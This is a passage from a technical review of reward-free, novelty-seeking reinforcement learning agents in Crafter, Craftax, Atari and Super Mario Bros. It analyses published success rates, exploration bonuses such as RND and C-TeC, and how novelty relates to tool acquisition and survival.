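Hafner answers that animals also have to adapt to survive. That is a fair defence of the game's realism, but it limits the general claim to worlds where inaction is fatal. A better reply is that survival pressure does little to explain why agents collect wood and place tables, since neither restores food, water or rest. A table helps a player survive only indirectly, by making it possible to craft swords and to mine stone for shelter, and the RND agent made a wood sword in only 2.6% of episodes and collected stone in only 0.6%. An agent that seeks novelty also gains little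 by standing still in a quiet world, because it sees nothing new. The danger in Crafter therefore matters more for agents that seek stability or control than for those trained with RND. Training the same agents with hunger, thirst and monsters switched off would show how much of the collecting depends on these dangers, but Hafner reports no such comparison.

### An achievement list made of acquisitions

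Of Crafter's 22 achievements, 16 are for collecting, making or placing something. The other six are for staying alive: drinking, eating a cow, eating a plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton and waking up. No achievement records how much of the map an agent has crossed or how many caves it has entered, so an agent that ignored every item and walked from one edge of the world to the other would score poorly.

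The achievement list also misses much of the behaviour that involves materials. Hafner trained one agent on the task reward for 50 million steps, and it dug tunnels, bridged lakes and closed cave entrances with stone to keep zombies out. The achievements record only that such an agent collected and placed stone. They also do not distinguish gathering from hoarding, because collecting wood counts once per episode however much the agent collects.

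Hafner, however, applied the same list of achievements to the random agent, so bias in the list can't explain why the RND agent collected wood twice as often, though it could hide other behaviour. The list even includes results that go against the general view, such as saplings, which the random agent collected in 50.2% of episodes and the RND agent in 34.1%. The comparison establishes that exploration raised the rate of some kinds of acquisition, but not that exploration favours acquisition over other activities, because the list contains no other activities. Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by reporting the area covered alongside the achievements, since Crafter gives them the player's coordinates and a map of the terrain, both hidden from the agent.

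### Items that cost little to take

Getting an item in Crafter takes time and materials, and is sometimes dangerous. Taking it doesn't close off any part of the world, and nobody else owns the trees or the iron. Zombies and skeletons attack the player, but they don't compete for materials.

Drawbacks of this kind can reverse the result in the door example. Suppose that going through the door with the tool permanently shuts the agent out of the original four positions. If there are six positions on the far side, the highest possible entropy is ln 6 ≈ 1.79, which is still more than the ln 4 ≈ 1.39 available without the tool, so an agent that maximises entropy should take the tool. If there are only three, the maximum is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the agent should leave the tool.

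Now suppose the door works as before, but a rival owns the tool and confines any agent it catches stealing it to a single position for the rest of the run. An agent that is caught has an entropy of zero, and one that gets away can reach ln 10 ≈ 2.30. An agent that maximises its average entropy per run does better by attempting the theft if the chance of being caught is below about 40%.

The general view can thus hold even when an item has serious drawbacks, provided it opens up many options. Scarcity may even strengthen the view, because a tool is worth taking early if a rival could take it first. But the claim has become that exploration favours items that open more options than they close, and whether an item does so has to be worked out for each world. The reward-free experiments in Crafter don't test how agents weigh such drawbacks, because items in the game have hardly any.

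### An experiment in which collecting reduces novelty

Hugessen and colleagues built a small game, Butterflies, in which collecting works against novelty. The player moves around a map on which butterflies fly at random, and the task is to catch them within a fixed number of steps. The agents never received a reward for doing so. One kind of agent was rewarded for surprise,

r = −ln p(s)

where p(s) is the probability of the new state according to a simple model fitted to what the agent has seen so far. Another received the same quantity with the opposite sign, so that familiar states earned more.

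The surprise-seeking agent learned to avoid the butterflies, and the agent that preferred familiar states learned to catch them. A simplified calculation shows why. On a map of 100 cells, two butterflies that fly independently can be arranged in 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways, so the entropy of their positions can be as high as ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. Catching one leaves 100 arrangements and lowers the maximum to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which reduces the surprise available to the agent.

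In a maze with no moving parts, the effects of the two objectives were reversed. The surprise-seeking agent consistently reached the goal over five training runs, while the other stood still. In Butterflies, the effects also depended on the size of the map. On a 10 × 10 map, avoiding butterflies was about as hard as catching them, and both agents changed the entropy by about the same amount relative to a random player. On a 32 × 32 map, butterflies were so easy to avoid that the surprise-seeking agent changed the entropy relatively little.

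This result is good evidence against the idea that explorers collect items regardless of what the items let them do. It is weaker evidence against the gateway argument, which predicts the same result because catching a butterfly makes no new actions possible. Butterflies has no item that opens up new actions the way wood does in Crafter.

### Worlds that change by themselves

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) argue more broadly in *SMiRL* that many of the games researchers use as standard tests are stable, meaning the agent stays within a narrow range of states unless it does something skilful. A novelty-seeking agent has to acquire skills in these games because little happens otherwise. In an unstable world, new things happen whatever the agent does, so it can get its reward by watching.

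To measure the difference, they compared the state entropy of three agents: one trained with RND, one trained to minimise surprise, and one acting at random. Five of their results are below. A positive number means the trained agent saw more varied states than the random one.

| Game | RND minus random | Surprise-minimising minus random |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 ± 1.7 | −26.5 ± 1.3 |
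| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 ± 1.4 | −2.9 ± 4.7 |
| Tetris | 1.5 ± 2.7 | −11.9 ± 2.1 |
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −43.1 ± 0.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 ± 0.7 | −7.3 ± 0.7 |

In Gravitar and Berzerk, seeking novelty led to far more variety than random play did. In Tetris and the two Doom scenarios it made almost no difference, because falling blocks and fireballs give even an unskilled agent plenty of variety.

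Berseth and colleagues trained novelty-seeking agents on Tetris and Doom without task reward, in six runs each. In Tetris, agents trained with RND or prediction-error curiosity created more and more distinct patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their scores fell as training went on. In Doom, they also got worse at avoiding fireballs. A simulated humanoid trained for novelty jumped off a cliff, which produced many different falls. Agents trained instead to minimise surprise played Tetris almost perfectly and learned to brace themselves at the cliff's edge.

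Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because they were unstable, and their suggestion that reality is more like them than like the usual test games is a conjecture. The falls are also weak evidence about an agent that can die only once, because the humanoid could always start again. Novelty helped in one of their own worlds, a house with pursuing enemies and a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The surprise-minimising agent did not explore well enough to reach the room until they added a bonus based on visit counts, which, like the reward for minimising surprise, did not come from a task.

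Crafter falls between the two kinds of world. Creatures wander, night comes and every episode has new terrain, so an idle player sees some change. But the player must act to add wood to the inventory or a table to the map. How strongly a novelty-seeking agent is drawn to items therefore depends on how much of its bonus comes from changes like these rather than from the scenery.

### Useful information that earns little reward

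*SENSEI* (2025) points out that something new may contain no useful information for any sensible task. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove that several exploration objectives can favour the less informative of two choices. In their main example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank. If it plays, the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and colours, which are partly random and follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

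Inspection gives the agent strictly more information than playing does. An agent that has inspected knows the rule and can generate display outputs itself, while one that has played instead cannot rule out a later ring, however long the silence lasts. Yet for a count-based bonus and any horizon of at least 64 steps, every optimal policy skips the inspection. Observations in this world have four possible labels, and the bonus for a label the agent has already seen N times is 1/√(N + 1). After inspecting, the agent sees the same label almost every time and, by a rough calculation, earns about 40 over 400 steps. With the display on, it can spread its observations over several labels and earn about 64.

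Rewards for surprising observations and for empowerment also favour the display. In a separate world with three states, an agent that maximises state entropy passes up a useful reading, goes to a random state and stays there. The objective allows this because it measures the spread of states over many runs, so runs that each stay in a different state count as varied. An agent that had to maximise entropy within one long run would need to keep moving.

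These proofs concern perfect optimisers in worlds built to make the objectives fail, and the agents give up information rather than a tool. The proofs also don't apply to every exploration reward. Total information gain without discounting rewards every strict improvement in what the agent can find out, provided the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each a nonzero probability.

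Trained agents may still have trouble estimating information gain, and pursuing it can be dangerous. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested agents in a grid world with no task reward, where lava kills the agent and ice makes it slide unpredictably. Over 10,000 steps and five rounds, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it kept returning to the ice to learn a random outcome and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or control, never died because it never left its starting state. Its reward looked only one step ahead, which may explain why it did not head for a larger area beyond the lava. An agent given the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world with fewer deaths per state discovered. The grid contained nothing to collect, so the experiment is evidence only about survival, which improved because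 the researchers added a reward for control.

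## What reward-free agents collect and craft in Crafter

The benchmark that Hafner published with Crafter in 2021 gives detailed figures on what reward-free agents gather in the game. Each agent had ten runs of a million steps, which is short by present standards, so a success rate of zero means only that the agent didn't get that far within a million steps.

Hafner compared an agent that picked its actions at random with two that explored without task reward, RND and Plan2Explore. He used RND's default settings for Atari games and built Plan2Explore on DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and learns how to act inside it. He also ran DreamerV2 with the task reward, using the same settings and number of steps as Plan2Explore, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of how much the task reward adds.

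The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the 16 achievements that consist of collecting, making or placing something.

| Achievement | Random | RND | Plan2Explore | DreamerV2 with task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 | 67.0 |
| Place plant | 44.6 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100.0 |
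| Place table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100.0 |
| Make wood sword | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 40.2 | 45.0 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100.0 |
| Place stone | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 29.0 | 90.0 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 | 86.0 |
| Place furnace | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 32.0 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 78.0 |
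| Make stone sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 78.0 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
| Make iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Make iron sword | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Collect diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

### More wood, fewer saplings

The two reward-free agents, RND and Plan2Explore, collected wood about twice as often as the random agent, placed a table almost four times as often and made a wood pickaxe roughly ten times as often. But they collected saplings less often than the random agent, RND by about a third and Plan2Explore by about half, and the gap was even larger for planting them.

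These changes nearly cancel out. Adding up a column and dividing by 100 gives the average number of different acquisitions per episode, which is 1.24 for the random agent, 1.28 for RND and 1.10 for Plan2Explore. Exploration therefore changed which kinds of acquisition the agents unlocked but did not increase the number of kinds per episode. Without the two sapling rows, the averages are 0.29 for the random agent, 0.73 for RND and 0.71 for Plan2Explore.

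The reward-free agents collected saplings less often than an agent acting at random. A sapling is the easiest item in the game to get, judging by how often random actions produce one, and the agents that Hafner trained on the task reward collected one in 67% to 97% of their episodes. The low sapling rate counts against the idea that reward-free agents collect wood and place tables because they like to have things.

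The gateway argument fits better, because an agent drawn to items that open up more of the game would favour wood over saplings. Wood leads to a table, and a table to pickaxes, swords and everything a pickaxe can mine. A sapling leads only to a plant, which the player can eat many hundreds of steps later if it survives, and each of the three agents ate one in fewer than 0.1% of episodes.

But novelty alone would produce much the same pattern, even if the agent ignored what the items lead to. Saplings soon become familiar to an agent that can pick them up in its first few episodes, and its bonus for them shrinks. Wood takes longer to become familiar, and tables longer still. Hafner suggests something similar, that agents without task reward may get bored of an activity after a few repetitions and move on. The success rates can't confirm this, because they average over all of training and would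 look the same whether the agent collected saplings steadily or only at the start.

He also reports each agent's average return, the task reward it would have earned per episode, over the last 100,000 steps. It was 2.1 for both the random agent and Plan2Explore, and 0.7 for RND. RND's return was 1.4 below the random agent's, but over the whole of training RND unlocked only about 0.4 fewer of the 22 achievements per episode. This suggests that RND had stopped unlocking some achievements by the end. The evidence is weak because the return also depends on health lost and regained, and the reported spread is at least 1.3 for each agent.

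### What chance can explain

The random agent is a weak baseline. Its steps largely cancel out, so it tends to stay near its starting point, while an agent that walks steadily in any direction will pass more trees. Some of the additional wood may therefore come from walking farther and occasionally pressing "do". An agent that walked steadily but chose its other actions at random would be a better control, but Hafner's benchmark doesn't include one.

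The later steps are harder to attribute to walking. A player can't place a table without first collecting wood, so dividing the table-placement rate by the wood-collection rate gives the share of wood-collecting episodes in which the player also placed a table. The same calculation works for tables and pickaxes.

| | Random | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of episodes with wood, share with a table | 18% | 34% | 35% |
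| Of episodes with a table, share with a wood pickaxe | 7% | 15% | 20% |

The reward-free agents apparently learned something about using the materials. Once they had wood, they were about twice as likely as the random agent to build a table, and once they had a table, they were two to three times as likely to make a pickaxe. Meeting more trees alone should have raised the shares less than this.

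Even so, these shares depend on how long the agent lives and how much wood it gathers. A success rate is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks an achievement at least once, and an agent that survives twice as long has about twice as many chances to choose the right action. Reporting achievements per thousand steps alongside the success rates would separate crafting skill from survival time.

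### How far up the technology tree

According to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Crafter's achievements form a hierarchy up to eight levels deep, with the diamond at the deepest level. The longest chain runs from wood to a table, a wood pickaxe, stone, a stone pickaxe, iron, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The player needs the stone pickaxe to collect iron (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026).

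RND collected stone, the fourth step of this chain, in about one episode in 170, and Plan2Explore did so in about one in 200. Both collected coal in about one in 1,000, and RND placed a furnace about as often. Neither agent had a measurable success rate for the stone pickaxe. That alone would explain the zeros in every row that involves iron or diamond.

Hafner writes that the reward-free agents occasionally made stone swords, yet he lists a success rate of 0.0% for both agents. These statements are compatible if swords appeared in fewer than one in 2,000 episodes, because rates below 0.05% round to zero. For example, if episodes lasted 200 steps, ten runs would contain 50,000 episodes, and up to 24 could include a stone sword without changing the printed figure. He also writes that PPO, a standard learning algorithm he trained on the task reward, learned to make stone tools, but its rates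 for those are also 0.0%. It is safest to treat the swords as isolated events.

DreamerV2's results suggest that the learning method did not limit Plan2Explore. With the task reward, the same kind of agent collected wood twice as often as Plan2Explore and stone about 85 times as often, but it was no more successful with iron. The task reward gives a point for each new achievement, so an agent that has learned to make a table gets another point for making a pickaxe and another for collecting stone. Plan2Explore's bonus does not specifically reward the next item in the tree. A cave or an unfamiliar stretch of coast may bring as large a bonus as a pickaxe, and each episode has new caves and coasts.

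A task reward doesn't always take an agent farther, however. Hafner also trained Rainbow, an algorithm that learns how much reward each action will bring. Rainbow placed a table in 52.3% of its episodes, three times as often as RND, but made a wood pickaxe in only 4.8% and collected stone in 0.2%. Both reward-free agents collected stone more often, though they placed far fewer tables. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that exploration pushes agents up the tree, but the difference is less than half a percentage point. Hafner gives no spread for the individual success rates, so one or two lucky runs out of ten could have produced that difference.

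### The Crafter score

Most later work quotes only the Crafter score from this benchmark. Plan2Explore scored 2.1%, RND 2.0% and the random agent 1.6%. With the task reward, Rainbow scored 4.3%, PPO 4.6% and DreamerV2 10.0%. Human experts scored 50.5%.

The score averages the logarithms of the success rates after adding 1 to each rate, so these percentages are not shares of the achievements. A rise from 24.4% to 49.6% for wood adds ln 50.6 − ln 25.4 ≈ 0.69 to the sum of logarithms. A rise from 0.3% to 2.5% for the wood pickaxe is about one-eleventh as large in percentage points but adds more, ln 3.5 − ln 1.3 ≈ 0.99.

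Hafner thinks this emphasis on rare achievements suits agents without task reward, which may try many things without perfecting any. The gap of 0.4 or 0.5 points between the reward-free agents and the random one is much larger than the reported spread of about 0.1.

The score is less useful for judging resource and tool acquisition. An agent that unlocked five easy achievements in every episode and none of the others would score about 1.9%, nearly the same as RND, even if it collected no wood. The score also gives drinking and sleeping the same weight as making pickaxes. Plan2Explore's narrow lead over RND comes entirely from waking up after sleep more often, and with RND's rate for that achievement it would score about 1.9%. Because the logarithm compresses large differences, DreamerV2 scores only five times as high as Plan2Explore, although it makes wood pickaxes 18 times as often.

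Exploration improves the scores slightly over chance, but the individual rates show a large relative improvement in the first three steps of the wood branch, a decline in the sapling branch, and almost nothing beyond stone.

### Adults, children and agents in the same game

Lidayan and colleagues compared agents of this kind with people who also had no set task. They recruited visitors to a children's museum and adults on a university campus, and analysed the play of 26 children, aged eight and over, and 24 adults. Each participant watched a short video about the controller buttons and could then play Crafter for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them what the game was for, and the screen showed no score.

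Lidayan and colleagues compared these players with four kinds of agent. Two had only intrinsic rewards: APT, which seeks state entropy, and NovelD, which gets a large bonus for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory, as measured by RND's prediction error. A third learned from the usual task reward, and a fourth acted at random. The researchers trained 13 copies of each learning agent for a million steps. All three learned with Rainbow, so the results reflect differences in their rewards more than in how they learn.

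The game differed slightly from Hafner's. Daylight lasted longer, and the five most advanced actions were missing because a handheld controller had no room for them. The agents also received the contents of each visible cell, the health levels and the inventory as labels rather than as an image. This should have made exploration easier than in Hafner's benchmark, at least early in the tree.

Lidayan and colleagues scored every player in five ways:

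- the average share of achievements unlocked per episode
- the average share of the map visited per episode
- the share of achievements unlocked at least once over all episodes
- breadth, which counts achievements level by level and stops after the first level that the player has not completed
- depth, which records how far down the tree the player's deepest achievement lies

A player who has mined stone but never found a sapling can score well on depth but badly on breadth. The map score measures travel, which Hafner's achievement list leaves out.

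Adults scored higher than both intrinsically motivated agents on all five measures, and higher than the children on all but breadth. The agent with the task reward beat the intrinsically motivated agents on most measures and came close to the adults on achievements per episode, which is nearly what its reward measures. Lidayan and colleagues found these differences statistically significant. They list no significant difference between the intrinsically motivated agents and the random one on any of the five measures, so their study adds little to Hafner's evidence that reward-free agents acquire more than they would by chance.

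Perhaps most surprisingly, the agents also covered less of the map than the adults did, even though the adults stopped to build things. So time spent exploring the landscape instead of the technology tree can't by itself explain the agents' low achievement scores.

People have advantages over the agents that are unrelated to their motives. More than half of the adults and about three quarters of the children had played Minecraft. A participant takes about 6,000 steps in 20 minutes of play, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many interactions as the people to reach similar scores. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people explore better because their motives differ from the agents' or because they already know what tools like the pickaxe do.

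In an exploratory analysis, Lidayan and colleagues transcribed what participants said to themselves while playing and had a language model pick out remarks that expressed a goal, such as needing to mine something. Among the ten children who talked enough to be included, those with a larger share of such remarks unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and the children who understood the game best may simply have found it easier to name a goal. Neither APT nor NovelD sets goals of this kind.

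The sampling may also understate what the agents achieved. Lidayan and colleagues analysed 25 episodes spread evenly across each agent's training, to match the number that people played. An achievement unlocked in 0.6% of episodes, RND's rate for stone in Hafner's benchmark, has only about a 14% chance of appearing in a sample of 25, so the depth score can miss it. The agents also chose many of their actions at random during the first quarter of training, because the researchers reduced the share of random actions gradually.

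### Longer runs, with and without the task reward

A million steps may be too few for a reward-free agent to progress further through the technology tree. Matthews and colleagues trained a plain PPO agent on the task reward in Craftax-Classic for a billion steps, which took less than an hour, and it averaged 90% of the highest possible reward. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore progress through the tree if it has enough practice and is rewarded for each advance.

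Many long experiments with exploration bonuses add the bonus to the task reward, so they can't show what exploration does by itself. Matthews and colleagues did this in Craftax. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) likewise tests RND, among other methods, for a billion steps in Craftax and measures success as a percentage of the maximum task reward. Its own method, which uses no exploration bonus, did about as well as the versions with one.

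Mohamed and colleagues trained their method, C-TeC, for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic and compared it with RND, E3B, ICM (prediction-error curiosity with an inverse model) and random actions. None of these agents received the task reward.

### How C-TeC computes its reward

In its idealised form, C-TeC's reward is high when the agent could reach many familiar future states. The software can't calculate this directly, so it learns to match moments with their consequences and bases the reward on how well they match.

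The software stores the agent's experience and picks out moments, each consisting of a state s and an action a. For each moment, it also picks a state s_f that the agent reached shortly afterwards. One network, φ, turns s and a into a vector of 64 numbers, and another, ψ, does the same for s_f. The software scales both vectors to length 1, so they lie on a sphere and the straight-line distance d between them is between 0 and 2.

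The two networks train on a matching task. Each moment in a batch has one true later state, and the later states of the other moments serve as wrong answers. Leaving out some details, the loss for one moment is

L = −ln( e^(−d_true) / Σ_j e^(−d_j) )

where the sum runs over all the candidates, including the true one. Suppose there are four candidates. If all lie at distance 1, the model gives the true one a probability of 25%, and the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If training moves the true one to 0.5 and the others to 1.5, the probability rises to 48% and the loss falls to 0.74. The networks therefore learn to place a moment near the states that usually follow it and far from the rest.

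The agent's reward is the distance that remains. In Craftax-Classic, Mohamed and colleagues add it up over the later states in the episode, with less weight on more distant ones:

i_t = Σ_k γ^k ‖φ(s_t, a_t) − ψ(s_{t+k})‖

The agent earns little intrinsic reward when an action nearly always has the same consequence, because the networks can put the two points close together. It earns more when an action has many different consequences, because no single point is close to all of them. Pure noise should not help the agent, because the networks have nothing to match and learn to ignore it. Mohamed and colleagues tested this in a large grid world with a patch of random colours, and the agent still covered the whole grid.

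The number γ determines how much future steps count toward the reward. In Craftax-Classic it is 0.3, so the successive weights are 1, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027, and the first three terms carry 97% of the total. If building a table lets the agent mine stone 50 steps later, that stone adds almost nothing to the reward for building the table. The agent can still learn to build the table for later rewards, because its learning algorithm uses a separate discount of 0.99, but RND and ICM use the same discount. C-TeC's formula resembles the gateway idea, but in the version run in Craftax-Classic, the reward depends almost entirely on the next few steps.

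### What C-TeC achieved

C-TeC unlocked more achievements than RND, ICM, E3B and the random agent. This is evidence that the choice of exploration reward affects how much an agent accomplishes in a game like Crafter, even after a billion steps.

Mohamed and colleagues measure performance by the sum of the success rates, which is the average number of different achievements per episode. They describe this as a measure of how many capabilities and useful objects the agent has discovered, but it leaves unclear how much of the performance was collecting and crafting. A higher total doesn't imply that an agent has gone farther up the technology tree. Across all 22 achievements in Hafner's benchmark, the total is 2.3 for the random agent, 2.1 for Plan2Explore and 1.9 for RND. The random agent never made anything from stone, and it leads because of its success rates on the sapling and sleep achievements.

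The project's web page, *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Temporal Contrastive Learning*, claims that C-TeC produces "more diverse behaviors" in Craftax without information about the task. A total across achievements can't establish that by itself, since an agent can raise it by unlocking the same few achievements more reliably. Mohamed and colleagues also include pictures of some achievements from one evaluation episode. These show that the agent can unlock them, but not how often it does. Success rates for each achievement, in the form Hafner used, would show whether the agent's behavior is more diverse and how often it unlocks each one.

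The achievements may also have influenced C-TeC indirectly. Mohamed and colleagues tried several ways of measuring distance and kept the one that worked best in Craftax, and they gave the agent a network with memory because it produced the best results there. The agent received no reward for achievements, but the researchers saw the achievement totals, and choosing settings by them can favour versions of the method that happen to suit Craftax. This is common practice and doesn't explain away the lead, but it makes the lead weaker evidence about exploration in general.

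A similar concern applies more strongly to their second comparison, between C-TeC and ETD in the original Crafter. ETD rewards an agent for reaching states that are many steps from anywhere it has already been in the episode. Again without task reward, C-TeC did significantly better. But Mohamed and colleagues tried several configurations of C-TeC and selected the best overall, while they ran ETD with its published settings. Some of the difference may come from that extra tuning.

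Mohamed and colleagues speculate that C-TeC outperformed ETD because it favours states from which the agent can reach many others, whereas ETD's reward depends on where the agent has already been. If they are right, this supports the gateway argument, because having wood or a table lets the agent reach many other states. C-TeC's short horizon in Craftax-Classic counts against the explanation, unless the Crafter runs used a much longer one. Training C-TeC in Crafter with γ at 0.3, 0.9 and 0.99 would test the explanation directly, by showing whether the agent makes more pickaxes as its horizon grows. Mohamed and colleagues varied γ in this way for their simulated robots and found that the best value differed from task to task.

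## Opening rooms and staying alive in Atari and Crafter

A player who opens a door or gets past a trap sees more of the game, so the gateway argument predicts that reward-free agents will learn to do both. Several Atari games test the prediction about doors better than Crafter does, because they have rooms or levels that an unskilled player never reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge, one agent trained only on RND's novelty bonus found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. The evidence about survival is harder to interpret, because a common setting in the training software trains agents to survive whether or not survival leads to anything new.

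### What dying costs a novelty-seeking agent

When the agent dies, the game software sends an end-of-episode signal, and the learning algorithm normally stops adding up future reward. RND's bonus is a squared error, so it is never negative, and each further step alive can only add to the total. This gives the agent a reason to survive even if it sees nothing new. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* reports that in Breakout and some other games, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive. If rewards were negative, an agent trained with the end-of-episode signal would learn to end the game as quickly as possible.

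If researchers remove the end-of-episode signal, so that the sum of future novelty bonuses continues into the next life, death reduces that sum only by the difference between what the agent would have collected by staying alive and what it collects after starting again. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and assuming for simplicity that bonuses don't shrink, a bonus of b on every future step adds up to b/(1 − γ), or 100b.

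Suppose new rooms pay 0.5 per step, and an agent that dies has to walk for 100 steps through familiar rooms that pay 0.1 before it gets back to the new ones. Staying alive is worth 50. If the sum continues after death, dying is worth

0.1 × (1 − 0.99^100)/0.01 + 0.99^100 × 50 ≈ 6.3 + 18.3 = 24.6

If the sum stops at death, dying is worth zero. The table adds two other situations.

| Where the agent is | Staying alive | Dying, sum continues | Dying, sum stops |
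|---|---|---|---|
| New rooms at 0.5 per step, 100 steps from the start | 50 | 24.6 | 0 |
| A game with nothing new, 0.1 per step everywhere | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A dead end at 0.05 per step, with 0.1 per step after a restart | 5 | 10 | 0 |

With the signal, the agent should avoid death in all three situations. Without it, the agent should still avoid death in the new rooms, but it has no preference between living and dying when everything is familiar, and in the dead end it does better by dying.

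The signal also affects how much risk an agent should take. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player trying a difficult manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. Say the room is worth 50, the attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and failure ends the game. Staying in familiar territory is worth 10. If rewards after death don't count, the attempt is worth only 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the agent should stay put. If they do count and a restart is also worth 10, the attempt is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the agent should try it. Burda and colleagues think this is closer to how people play, since the only consequence of a game over for a person is the tedium of replaying the opening.

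Survival in an experiment that keeps the signal is therefore poor evidence that exploration favours staying alive. Even without the signal, the agent's reason to survive may be temporary, because it loses less by dying as the novelty bonus fades.

### Curious agents in Breakout, Pong and Super Mario Bros.

The 2018 *Large-Scale Study* was an early test of what agents driven by prediction-error curiosity do across many games when they receive neither the score nor the end-of-episode signal. It covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. Most results are averages of three training runs.

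In most of the Atari games, the agents' scores rose during training. The researchers report that the agents avoided dying, and explain that dying returns an agent to the start of the game, where it can already predict what will happen. In Breakout, for example, each brick the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, but running out of lives restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times.

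This explanation matches the first row of the table, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Keeping the ball in play delays the reset and also produces new brick patterns, so an agent that sought only new patterns would learn the same skill. A version of Breakout that kept the damaged wall after a game over would separate the two explanations.

As training went on in Pong, the agent's episodes against the computer grew longer even though its score levelled off, which the researchers take as a sign that it was maximising the number of bounces. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually grew long enough to reach a limit of the Atari emulator. The background then began to change colour at random and the game stopped responding to the controls. The sudden jump in episode length at that point reflects this software fault, but the steady rise before it shows that the agents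 had learned to keep the ball in play. Pong has no deaths, so this result is more about avoiding an interruption than about survival.

The games in which curious agents did worse than random play include Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

Super Mario Bros. provides clearer evidence about opening areas. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel instead of 128, a curiosity-driven agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The reward was the same in both setups, so the improvement came from more stable learning. This fits the expectation that better explorers get through more gateways, although designers of games like Mario lay out levels so that new scenery and progress usually lie in the same direction.

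### Keys and doors in Montezuma's Revenge

An agent acting at random rarely makes progress in Montezuma's Revenge. According to Burda and colleagues, it picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

RND agents trained on the game without access to the score, in five runs per setting, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms. The best setting removed the end-of-episode signal and used a discount factor of 0.999, and one of its runs found 21 rooms. With that factor, novelty 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, compared with 0.7% at the more usual 0.99. Agents with the 0.99 factor found fewer rooms, as expected from the gateway argument in a game where rewarding events can be hundreds of steps apart.

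The agents also scored points without being rewarded for them. In four of the five runs with the best setting, the highest score in a single episode was 6,700, which is above the average human score of 4,753 that Burda and colleagues quote. They explain that an agent has to do some of the things that earn points, such as getting a key to open a door, to reach the more interesting states in new rooms. The agents didn't keep up these scores, because they had no incentive to continue picking up an object once it had become repetitive.

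This is the best Atari evidence for the gateway argument. An agent rewarded only for unfamiliar images learned to use keys, which open doors to unfamiliar rooms. The decline in scores also fits the argument, because a novelty bonus makes a tool valuable only until the places it opens become familiar.

The count of 21 rooms covers a whole training run, so the agent may not have reached them all in one life. Burda and colleagues also don't count the keys and doors used by the agents trained without the score. Points are only a rough substitute for that count, because players can also earn them by collecting gems and killing enemies. A count of keys taken and doors opened per episode would show whether the agents kept using keys or stopped once it was no longer new.

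Keys are also scarce in this level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), a player must visit at least 15 rooms, collect at least three keys, and keep two of them until the third-to-last room to finish the level. The player therefore has to walk past doors it could open.

RND agents rarely did this, even when they also received the score. Burda and colleagues say the bonus gives an agent too little incentive to save its keys. They conclude that RND handles the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to pick up or avoid an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over a long time. The agents that received the score used a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus, so novelty 1,000 steps away counted for about 0.004% of its value, while opening the nearest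 door brought a reward much sooner.

The choice of bonus matters too. Burda and colleagues compared RND with a bonus for errors in predicting the next image's features, again with the game score included in the reward. The agent rewarded for these errors ended up moving back and forth between two rooms without opening anything new, and averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND. To stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time. An agent near the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across, so its bonus there never faded.

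### Playing near skulls and lasers

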